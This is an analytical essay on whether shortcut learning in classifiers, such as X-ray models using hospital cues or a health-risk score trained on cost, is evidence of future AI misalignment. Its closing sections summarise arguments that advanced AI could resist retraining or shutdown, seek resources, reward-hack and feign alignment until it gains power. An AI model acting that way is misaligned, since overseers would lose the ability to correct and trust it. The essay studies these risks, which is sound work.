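# Whether proxy failures in supervised deep learning are good evidence for future AI goal misalignment

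## What it means for a classifier to learn a proxy, and what that could show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, X-rays or job applications, into categories. Deep-learning classifiers have often scored well in testing by relying on something that usually appeared alongside what their makers wanted them to detect. Some AI safety researchers see these cases as early, small-scale examples of a failure they fear in advanced AI, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Other researchers see them as ordinary statistical errors that engineers found and fixed, with little bearing on how future systems will behave.

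### Supervised training and its proxies

Most of these classifiers are products of supervised training. Engineers collect examples and attach to each one a label, the answer they want back. They feed the examples to a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers (its parameters) in successive layers; "deep" refers to the number of layers. For each example the network produces an output, and a loss function converts the mismatch between output and label into a number, large for a bad answer and small for a good one. Write $f_\theta$ for the network with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $N$ examples, $y_i$ for its label and $\ell$ for the loss on a single example. Training is then a search for parameters that make the average loss small:

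$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

An algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower this average, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. Before training, the engineers set some examples aside as a test set. The network never trains on these, so a good score on them is a sign that it has done more than memorise the training examples.

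The designers' purpose is not in the formula and reaches the network only through proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the designers want. The loss is one such proxy. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, observe that designers have to write down an objective that is "only a simplified proxy of what they really want". In image classification, designers want a model that classifies any picture correctly, but the objective they write down is to make the fewest mistakes on one particular collection of labelled pictures.

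The label can also be a proxy. An employer who wants software to pick out strong candidates has no direct measure of strength, and may use a record of past hires instead. A network that matched those labels perfectly would still be wrong, because it would reproduce the old hiring habits. This is a target error, meaning that the label itself measures the wrong thing.

The data also acts as a proxy, since a collection of photographs stands in for the visible world and a score on that collection stands in for an ability such as recognising objects. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a dataset loses its value once a high score on it stops being a reliable sign of the ability its users care about. If an incidental cue accompanies the label throughout the collection, the network can use that cue as a proxy too.

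### Cows and camels

The usual illustration is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) about a network that has to tell cows from camels. It has a real precedent in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed two photographs of cows by the sea for which a commercial image-labelling service did not include "cow" in its top five labels.

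A training set might contain 500 photographs of cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 of camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. A rule that ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand would classify 950 of the 1,000 photographs correctly, or 95%. It would score about 95% again on a test set from the same source, but 50% on photographs where the background is unrelated to the animal. If the pairing were reversed, with 95% of the cows on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, it would score 5%. The rule is the same in all four cases, and only the photographs differ. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

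A rule that recognised the animals themselves would score 100% everywhere, but training may settle for the background because using it already removes most of the loss. Under cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, the loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that always gives each animal 50% has an average loss of 0.69. One that uses only the background, and gives 95% to the animal that usually goes with it, has an average loss of 0.20, which is about 70% lower. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 50 photographs with the unusual background, and a large network may be able to reduce that by memorising them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* makes the same point more generally, saying that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple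 predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as a very easy signal whose use "barely hurts the loss".

Two experiments have measured this. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) replaced the photographs with lists of simulated measurements, some representing the animal and some the background. The animal measurements determined the label exactly, but their scale was a hundred times smaller than the background's, and animal and background went together in 95% to 99% of cases. The researchers trained models in the ordinary way, then shuffled the backgrounds among the test examples. The error rate was 40% to 47%. The 47% came from the test set in which cows and camels were equally common, where guessing would have given 50%. A model trained on shuffled backgrounds made no errors, which shows that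 the animal measurements were enough for a perfect answer despite their smaller scale.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran a harsher experiment, in which a network classified handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect digit recognition would match the labels only 75% of the time. They then coloured the images red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test set. A network trained on greyscale images scored about 73% on both. Colour predicted the training labels better than digit shape did, so a network that ignored colour would have had a higher training loss.

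Neither result shows that the shortcut is inevitable. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on another version of the coloured digits picked up colour quickly, but the digit itself became dominant later in training. Using fewer examples per training step reduced the bias towards colour, and random noise in the images increased it.

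### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". This definition depends on the difference between two kinds of test data. Test data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) if they come from the same source as the training data and are sampled the same way, as when one collection is split at random. They are o.o.d. (out-of-distribution) if they differ systematically from the training data, as photos of cows on a beach would if the training photos showed cows on grass.

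The rules a network might learn differ in which data they work on. Many fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on an i.i.d. test. Shortcuts work on both but fail on o.o.d. tests, while the intended rule works on all three. An ordinary held-out test set reveals overfitting but not shortcuts, because the misleading cue is also present in the test set.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network and simple pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but dropped to random guessing once position no longer distinguished stars from moons. At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.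 People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours that rule, and the researchers concede that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned the position rule.

Li and colleagues point out that there is still no agreed formal definition, and the candidates differ in how much they cover. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in use. Taken strictly, this excludes the grass behind the cows, because the animal already determines the label and the grass adds no information. Li and colleagues' own definition is much broader. They prove that if some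 feature tracks the label exactly, then any classifier with less than perfect accuracy has a shortcut relative to that feature. The 2020 definition covers the grass without counting every error as a shortcut.

### Misalignment and goal misgeneralization

A system is misaligned when it pursues ends its designers did not intend, not when it merely lacks the ability to achieve the intended ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific assessment, treats misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This definition is easy to meet. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that some misalignment in artificial agents would be unsurprising, and that anyone who predicts such agents will disempower humanity needs a much stronger sense of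 the word.

Goal misgeneralization is a narrower kind of failure, in which a system trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them towards an unintended end. The standard example is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the place where a coin had always been during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a strict subset of generalization failures, which excludes systems that get stuck or act at random in the new setting.

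In their account, it arises when two versions of a model both do well on the training data but differ afterwards, and which one training produces depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance. The cow problem is an example of this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces misalignment to two sources, an incorrect specification and one that leaves too much open. A target error in a hiring model resembles the first, and a background rule resembles the second. These are real similarities in how training can go wrong, but a rule for sorting photographs may contain nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

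### What "good evidence" means

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that advanced AI systems will be misaligned in some serious sense, and $E$ the observation that classifiers often learn shortcuts. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(\text{not }M\mid E)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid \text{not }M)}$$

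The posterior odds of misalignment equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the shortcuts if future AI will be misaligned, divided by the probability of seeing them if it won't be. If the ratio is near 1, seeing the shortcuts should hardly change anyone's estimate of the odds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% probability of future misalignment, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. She thinks shortcuts in today's classifiers are 95% likely if misalignment is coming. If she thinks they are 90% likely even if it isn't, because any statistical learner will use whatever predicts the labels, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Observing shortcuts then raises her odds to 0.26 and her probability to about 21%. If she instead thinks shortcuts would be only 30% likely in a world where advanced systems turn out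 as intended, because training there would tend to find the intended rule, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Observing shortcuts then raises her odds to 0.79 and her probability to about 44%.

The two calculations differ only in the probability of shortcuts in a world without future misalignment, and the disagreement is largely about that probability. People who see the classifier failures as ordinary errors think it is high, while those who see them as early instances of misalignment have to argue that it is lower, or point to a more specific feature of the cases that would be surprising in such a world. The prior probability of misalignment is a separate matter, since someone can think misalignment very likely on other grounds and still regard the classifier cases as poor evidence for it.

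The answer also depends on how broadly one defines a shortcut. On Li and colleagues' definition, almost every imperfect classifier has one, so the mere existence of shortcuts would be close to certain under both hypotheses and the ratio would be close to 1. Demonstrations that researchers built on purpose have a similar weakness. Researchers who colour digits so that colour predicts the label better than shape does can expect the network to use colour, whichever hypothesis is true. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their own examples were designed to display goal misgeneralization and therefore provide little information on how likely it is in practice. Failures that arose unintentionally in working systems can be more informative.

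We also cannot multiply the ratio by itself for each new case. At 3.2 per case, six cases would raise the invented 20% to over 99%, which is absurd. Multiplying works only if the cases are independent once we know whether $M$ is true, and classifiers that share a training method and a tendency to rely on easy cues don't meet that condition. After the first few cases, another of the same kind adds little evidence.

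## Six cases that both sides cite

The six cases that both sides cite involve three different faults, though writers on both sides often list them as if the same thing had gone wrong in each. In some cases, the label measured the wrong thing, which is a target error. In others, the labels were roughly right, but the model relied on a misleading cue that happened to accompany them. In the face-analysis case, the most likely cause is too few training examples of some kinds of people.

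Only target errors and misleading cues are proxy failures, because they involve a substitute for what the designers wanted. Thin data makes a model inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs but doesn't replace the target.

| Case | Fault | Deep network? | When the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk score | Target error | Not known | In nationwide use |
| Pneumonia risk and asthma | Target error | No | Before use |
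| Amazon's recruiting model | Probably a target error | Not known | During development, though recruiters saw its output |
| Pneumonia detector | Misleading cue | Yes | In research |
| COVID-19 X-ray models | Misleading cue | Yes | After publication; at least one had reached hospitals |
| Commercial face analysis | Probably thin data | Two of three vendors said so | On sale |

The two X-ray cases are the only proxy failures here in systems known to be deep networks. The target errors are still somewhat relevant to deep learning, since a more powerful model would have reproduced the wrong label more accurately, but they are weak evidence of what deep networks in particular tend to learn.

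### Labels that measured the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to score patients and find those with the greatest need. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used product gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

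The product was meant to predict patients' need for care, but it predicted the cost of their care. Cost is a plausible substitute because sick people generally use more care, but it also depends on how easily people can get care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In the hospital's data, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits.

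At the same score, Black patients were sicker. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Black patients made up only about 12% of the sample, so they were overrepresented even before the correction, and a headcount of who got into the programme would not have revealed the problem.

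The researchers found the bias while running routine statistical checks on the hospital's data, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The product was already in use nationwide. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* reports that Obermeyer later said "no one caught it", including the manufacturer, the hospitals that bought the product, and the doctors and patients. Unlike most outside auditors, his team could see the data going into the product, the scores coming out, and what happened to the patients afterwards.

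The team then worked unpaid with the manufacturer to fix the model. In a test aimed at improving a later version of the product, they retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost. This reduced the bias by 84%, according to the trade publication HealthExec. Obermeyer and colleagues did not describe the product as a deep network, and a much simpler model trained on cost would have had the same fault.

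An older case has a similar structure. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. AUC here is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

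Another of the models was a set of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below that of other patients. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, along with others they couldn't see, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression for use on patients. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the same records with a model that adds up a separate, visible contribution from each patient characteristic and from some pairs of characteristics. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but an expert could now see and edit its contribution. The model was not a deep network, and its accuracy was close to that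 of the best opaque methods.

The asthma error came from the label rather than from a misleading cue. The label recorded deaths under the treatment that patients received, while the designers needed to know how much danger each patient would be in without it. More data from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, and a model that predicted every death correctly would still have rated asthma patients as safer.

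Amazon's recruiting model is harder to classify because there is no technical paper and the public account comes from anonymous sources. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, drew on interviews with five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh started work in 2014 and built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, using about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges, and it favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

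Dastin did not say what label the models were trained to predict. If Amazon had hired men and women at equal rates, the word "women's" would not have predicted who got hired, however few women applied. The labels probably reflected earlier decisions that favoured men, which would make this a target error. But it is not a clear example of a model doing well on a proxy, because Dastin's sources also said that the system often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random.

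Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but had not relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its output. Dastin did not report what type of model the tool used.

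### Cues that revealed where an X-ray came from

The next two cases involve deep networks that analyze chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a pneumonia detector would work in hospitals that had not supplied its training data. They simulated a screening task using 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network at Indiana University. Their detector, a convolutional network with about 7 million parameters, reproduced a published system called CheXNet.

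The pneumonia detector trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The first figure overstated its accuracy within each hospital, since the same detector scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined set was easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH X-rays. Ranking patients only by the pneumonia rate at their hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

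Zech and colleagues trained a second network to test whether it could tell the hospitals apart. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong cue was the metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image to mark left or right. Other parts of the image also contained cues. When the researchers divided an NIH image into 49 regions, most of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

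A second network's success at identifying the hospital shows only that the information was available, though people often retell it as proof that the pneumonia detector recognised the hospital. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing each hospital's share of the cases.

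| Pneumonia rate in the data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on new X-rays from both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the training hospitals, the better the detector did at those hospitals and the worse it did at Indiana, which was not in the training data. When the rates were equal, it did almost as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. The Indiana estimates are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the detector was using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

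The original detector was still useful elsewhere despite the shortcut. It scored 0.815 at Indiana, higher than detectors trained on the NIH data alone (0.725) or the Mount Sinai data alone (0.756), although the margins of error overlap. The clearest harm was that the shortcut made the detector look better than it was, since anyone who tested it only on data from the first two hospitals would have expected 0.931.

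Zech and colleagues found the fault in their own reproduction. As a remedy, they advised testing such systems at a range of outside hospitals before using them. They warned that building a model for a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency department's with 100% accuracy, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand.

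The COVID-19 models came closer to the extreme rows of that table. Early in the pandemic, researchers often built training sets from X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so anything that revealed the source predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined recent deep-learning systems that other groups had proposed and found that they relied on such confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The cues included text markers on the images, according to the researchers' department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington.

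Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* describes how researchers looked for shortcuts in these models. The models performed worse on new datasets, which suggested a shortcut without identifying it. The researchers then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers also used generative models to transform the images, and edited some by hand.

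At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that it was safe to assume clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The study led to recommendations for better training data and closer inspection of models before clinical use, but not to a repaired product.

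DeGrave and colleagues also identified a weakness in the advice from the pneumonia study. Testing at an outside hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the same cue may work there too. For example, doctors insert a tube called a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so X-rays labelled as showing the condition often show a drain as well. A model that relies on drains can do well in any hospital that treats the condition, but miss new patients who don't have a drain yet. Zech and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested it on two large public collections, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, and found that performance fell after the researchers excluded images with drains.

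Later work on COVID-19 X-rays shows that performance can also drop within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a deep network on X-rays from one institution and measured an AUC of 0.76. On a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution, which extended almost a year beyond the first, the AUC was 0.67. The study did not test for a particular shortcut. A drop in performance alone could come from a misleading cue, a change in the patients or disease, or an unlucky division of the data, so the hand-edited images and the excluded drains are stronger evidence of shortcuts.

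### Faces with too few examples

Commercial face analysis fits least well with the other cases. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by gender and skin type. No product had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women the rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. IBM and Face++ said they used deep learning, while Microsoft's documentation was less specific.

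These products were on sale when the outside audit exposed the errors. All three companies then released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the repairs. But the second audit used the same photographs as the first, so some of the improvement could be specific to that set.

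The most likely explanation for the unequal accuracy is too little training data on darker-skinned people, because the face collections that researchers commonly used at the time consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. They made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two of the collections that Buolamwini and Gebru examined. The companies' own training data were not public, and an audit of a product's answers cannot rule out that it relied on a misleading cue such as hair length or make-up. But neither audit found such a cue, and the labels seem to have measured what the designers intended. Without evidence of a proxy, the case shows unequal accuracy and should not count as a proxy failure.

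### The tank story

The most famous example of a misleading cue probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network correctly classified every photograph the researchers had held back from training, but failed on a new batch from the Pentagon. Someone then noticed that the tank photographs had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

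Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected several decades of retellings and found no original source for any of them. The retellings differ on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, on when the events took place (anywhere from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War), and on whether clouds, shadows, the time of day or the film development gave the tanks away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus helped spread the story in the early 1990s. He and Stuart Dreyfus called it a legend in a 1992 article, but he dropped that word when he retold it in a book the same year.

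The tank story likely began with a question from the audience at a conference. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks and had suggested that it was only telling a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone confirmed this. At about that time, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Related reports describe a processing step that removed differences in absolute brightness, so Branwen doubts that their system could have made the mistake in the story.

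Another popular story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, has a real source, but the network's creators trained a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. Branwen also questions some cases of skin-cancer software that responded to rulers or purple ink in photographs. Dermatologists measure and mark the spots that worry them, so those cues may remain useful on real patients.

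Accidents like the one in the tank story have happened. In a fish-recognition competition, a network could predict the species from the boat on which the photograph was taken, and it failed on the competition's validation set. In another case, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day. The resulting classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

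## The case that these are early instances of misalignment

People who read the classifier failures as early instances of misalignment point out that in each case, engineers trained a system on something they could measure, and the system scored well in a way they had not intended. Brian Christian built his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) around this similarity. He told Wiblin and Harris (2021), on episode 92 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that in 2016 he saw two groups of researchers converging, one studying the ethics of data-driven software already in use and the other studying the long-term safety of AI. Christian suspected that both were working on how to make machine-learning systems do what people want. In his view, that problem affects a parole formula with six parameters as well as a language model with 100 billion.

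About half of the people Christian asked disagreed. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, agreed and told him that the problems were closely related even at a technical level. By 2021, Christian thought more people had come to share his view.

However, problems that fit the same description can have different causes. If a six-parameter formula can be misaligned, misalignment in this sense requires neither deep learning nor anything much like a goal. Examples are easy to find by that standard, but they are weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. Anyone making the case from present failures has to identify which of their features would persist in advanced systems, and explain why. *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2023), attempts to do this.

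### An argument from current systems

Dung defines alignment in terms of a system's goals, using a minimal notion of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. This is usually true when the system moves towards the same state from many situations and returns to it after a disturbance. For example, a chess program can have the goal of capturing the opponent's queen, because people can often predict its moves by assuming that it does. Dung says the goals of supervised systems may be harder to specify and depend on the training task.

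Bad results alone don't show misalignment. A crude chess program that loses to mediocre players may still have the intended goal and just be bad at chess. So Dung needs a way to rule out inability, and he applies it to two main cases. One is ChatGPT in January 2023, which would confidently claim that 47 was larger than 64, or explain how to make a petrol bomb if the user presented the request as make-believe. The other is a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game score as its reward. The score came from hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to circle in one spot, repeatedly crashing into another boat and a wall, because this scored more than racing did.

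He gives three reasons to think that these systems did not simply lack ability:

- The intended behaviour was no harder than what the systems actually did. Most people can avoid racist remarks and steer a boat around a course, but many can't write as fluently as ChatGPT or match the program's score.
- Less capable systems sometimes behave better. A weaker language model may not pick up a subtle stereotype in its training text, and a weaker game-player may never find the profitable circle. If greater ability causes the bad behaviour, a lack of ability can't explain it.
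- Small changes to a prompt, such as asking a language model to work step by step, can improve its answers, so it must have had the ability already.

Dung concedes in a footnote that ability and alignment sometimes can't be separated cleanly. A chatbot that generalizes poorly from human feedback may revert to patterns it learned from predicting text, and making it more capable could fix that.

His reasons apply better to some of the classifiers than to others. The health-risk score seems to have been trained on the wrong target, since changing the target removed most of the bias. Inability is a serious alternative explanation for the pneumonia detector's failure, because telling two hospitals apart is much easier than finding pneumonia, and the detector was only moderately accurate within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues varied the training data but not the network's ability, so we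 can't tell from their results whether a weaker network would have relied on the hospital less. The network also takes only an image as input, so researchers can't reword a prompt for it.

Dung draws five features of misalignment from his two cases. It can be hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect. OpenAI did not expect its program to circle. The circling was obvious to anyone watching, but a different layout of targets might have rewarded finishing the race slowly, which could have been mistaken for poor play. Misalignment can also be hard to remedy. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human ratings partly to stop false and offensive answers, and had strong commercial reasons to succeed, but the problem persisted. Misalignment doesn't depend on one training method, since it appeared in systems trained to predict text, to please human raters and to score points. It tends to make a system less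 useful. Finally, some degree of misalignment is the default outcome of machine learning, because designers usually need many rounds of correction to get the goal right.

Dung acknowledges that two cases can't establish what is typical. The classifier failures support some points on his list, particularly the difficulty of detection, but they fit the claim about usefulness less well. The pneumonia detector was useful in Indiana despite its shortcut, and hospitals bought the health-risk score without noticing its fault.

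### What greater capability would change

Dung gives two reasons for thinking that the risk from advanced AI might be lower. One is that developers have less incentive to deploy misaligned systems if those systems are less useful and, when advanced, more dangerous. He notes that commercial and military competition would push the other way. The health-risk score suggests another problem with this reason, since a fault deters buyers only if they can see it.

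His other reason for optimism is that greater capability solves some alignment problems. Human raters would have marked down many of ChatGPT's bad answers if they had seen them during training. A more capable model might generalize better from the ratings it received and give fewer such answers.

Even so, he expects most of the difficulties to grow. The larger a network is, the harder it is to predict what it will learn. Failures also become harder to detect once the system's work exceeds its supervisors' expertise. If an AI wrote scientific papers that no human could check, its developers might not know whether it was advancing knowledge or producing convincing errors. More capable systems are also better at finding ways to score well without doing the intended task. Designers will probably still need proxies, because many important aims, such as winning a war without violating human rights,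 are hard to measure and conflict with one another.

Engineers now retrain a misaligned system or switch it off, but these remedies might also stop working. Either one would make a sufficiently advanced system less likely to achieve its existing goal, so the system would have a reason to resist, and it might be able to. Developers could then no longer proceed by trial and error. Dung adds that such a system would probably develop situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is an AI in training and of what its designers want. It could then behave well until it had enough power to do otherwise, which he calls deceptive alignment. In that case, misalignment would no longer make a system seem less useful, because the system would try to seem useful in order to get deployed.

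Very little of this relies on image classifiers. The argument about scoring well without doing the task mainly concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In footnote 17, Dung extends it to supervised learning by analogy. He imagines an image-recognition system that misclassifies every picture, but systematically and with impressive perceptual skill. He says one might call this misalignment "in a sense", though the terms apply more loosely because the system has no clearly defined reward. He does not discuss any of the medical or hiring models.

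He also says in his conclusion that he has mostly set aside goal misgeneralization, the kind of misalignment the pneumonia detector most resembles. So someone could accept his whole argument and still think the X-ray cases add almost nothing to it. Anyone who uses them as evidence has to explain how a classifier's shortcut would become an advanced system's goal.

### From training signals to harmful goals

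Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, propose a way this could happen. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They assume that developers will train it first on large amounts of data and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human judgements. They argue that, all else being equal, training is more likely to instil goals that have been more consistently correlated with reward. A misaligned goal could be consistently correlated with reward in several ways.

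The reward might contain a consistent error. If human raters often reward false answers that they believe, a system that aims to convince people will receive more reward than one that aims to tell the truth. This resembles the target error in the health-risk score. Reward can also correlate with an incidental feature of the training tasks, much as pneumonia correlated with one hospital. Ngo and colleagues accept that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many such correlations. But some might remain, because some behaviours, such as acquiring resources, help with a great many real tasks. The hospital cue was an accident of two datasets and largely lost its value when the researchers equalised the pneumonia rates. Designing a varied set of realistic tasks in which resources don't help is much harder.

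They also describe systems that become fixated on the reward mechanism itself, such as the number a supervisor records, but none of the six classifier cases resembles this.

Ngo and colleagues define goals more strictly than Dung does. They say a system has a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting which will lead to outcomes it favours. They take no firm position on how far existing networks do this, but expect it to become much more common because planning uses limited data efficiently and helps with long tasks.

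The difference between incompetence and goal misgeneralization matters in practice for a system that predicts the results of possible actions and then scores those results. Better predictions make the system more competent, but if the scoring is wrong, they also make it better at achieving the wrong thing. Methods that normally improve generalization could therefore do nothing, or even make matters worse. A classifier has no separate planning ability of this kind for engineers to improve.

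Ngo and colleagues expect some goals to extend beyond the tasks in training. For example, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions in English also followed them in French. A goal that covers long periods and new situations gives a system reasons to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and keep its goal unchanged. If the system also understands its training, it has a reason to behave well during training, because good behaviour earns trust and protects the goal from modification. Training would then reward the good behaviour and reinforce the misaligned goal that produced it.

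In reply to the objection that a highly capable AI would understand what its developers wanted, Ngo and colleagues argue that it could understand a goal without having it. The training algorithm favours whatever gives a low loss, along with properties such as simplicity, but does not inherently favour goals that people would endorse.

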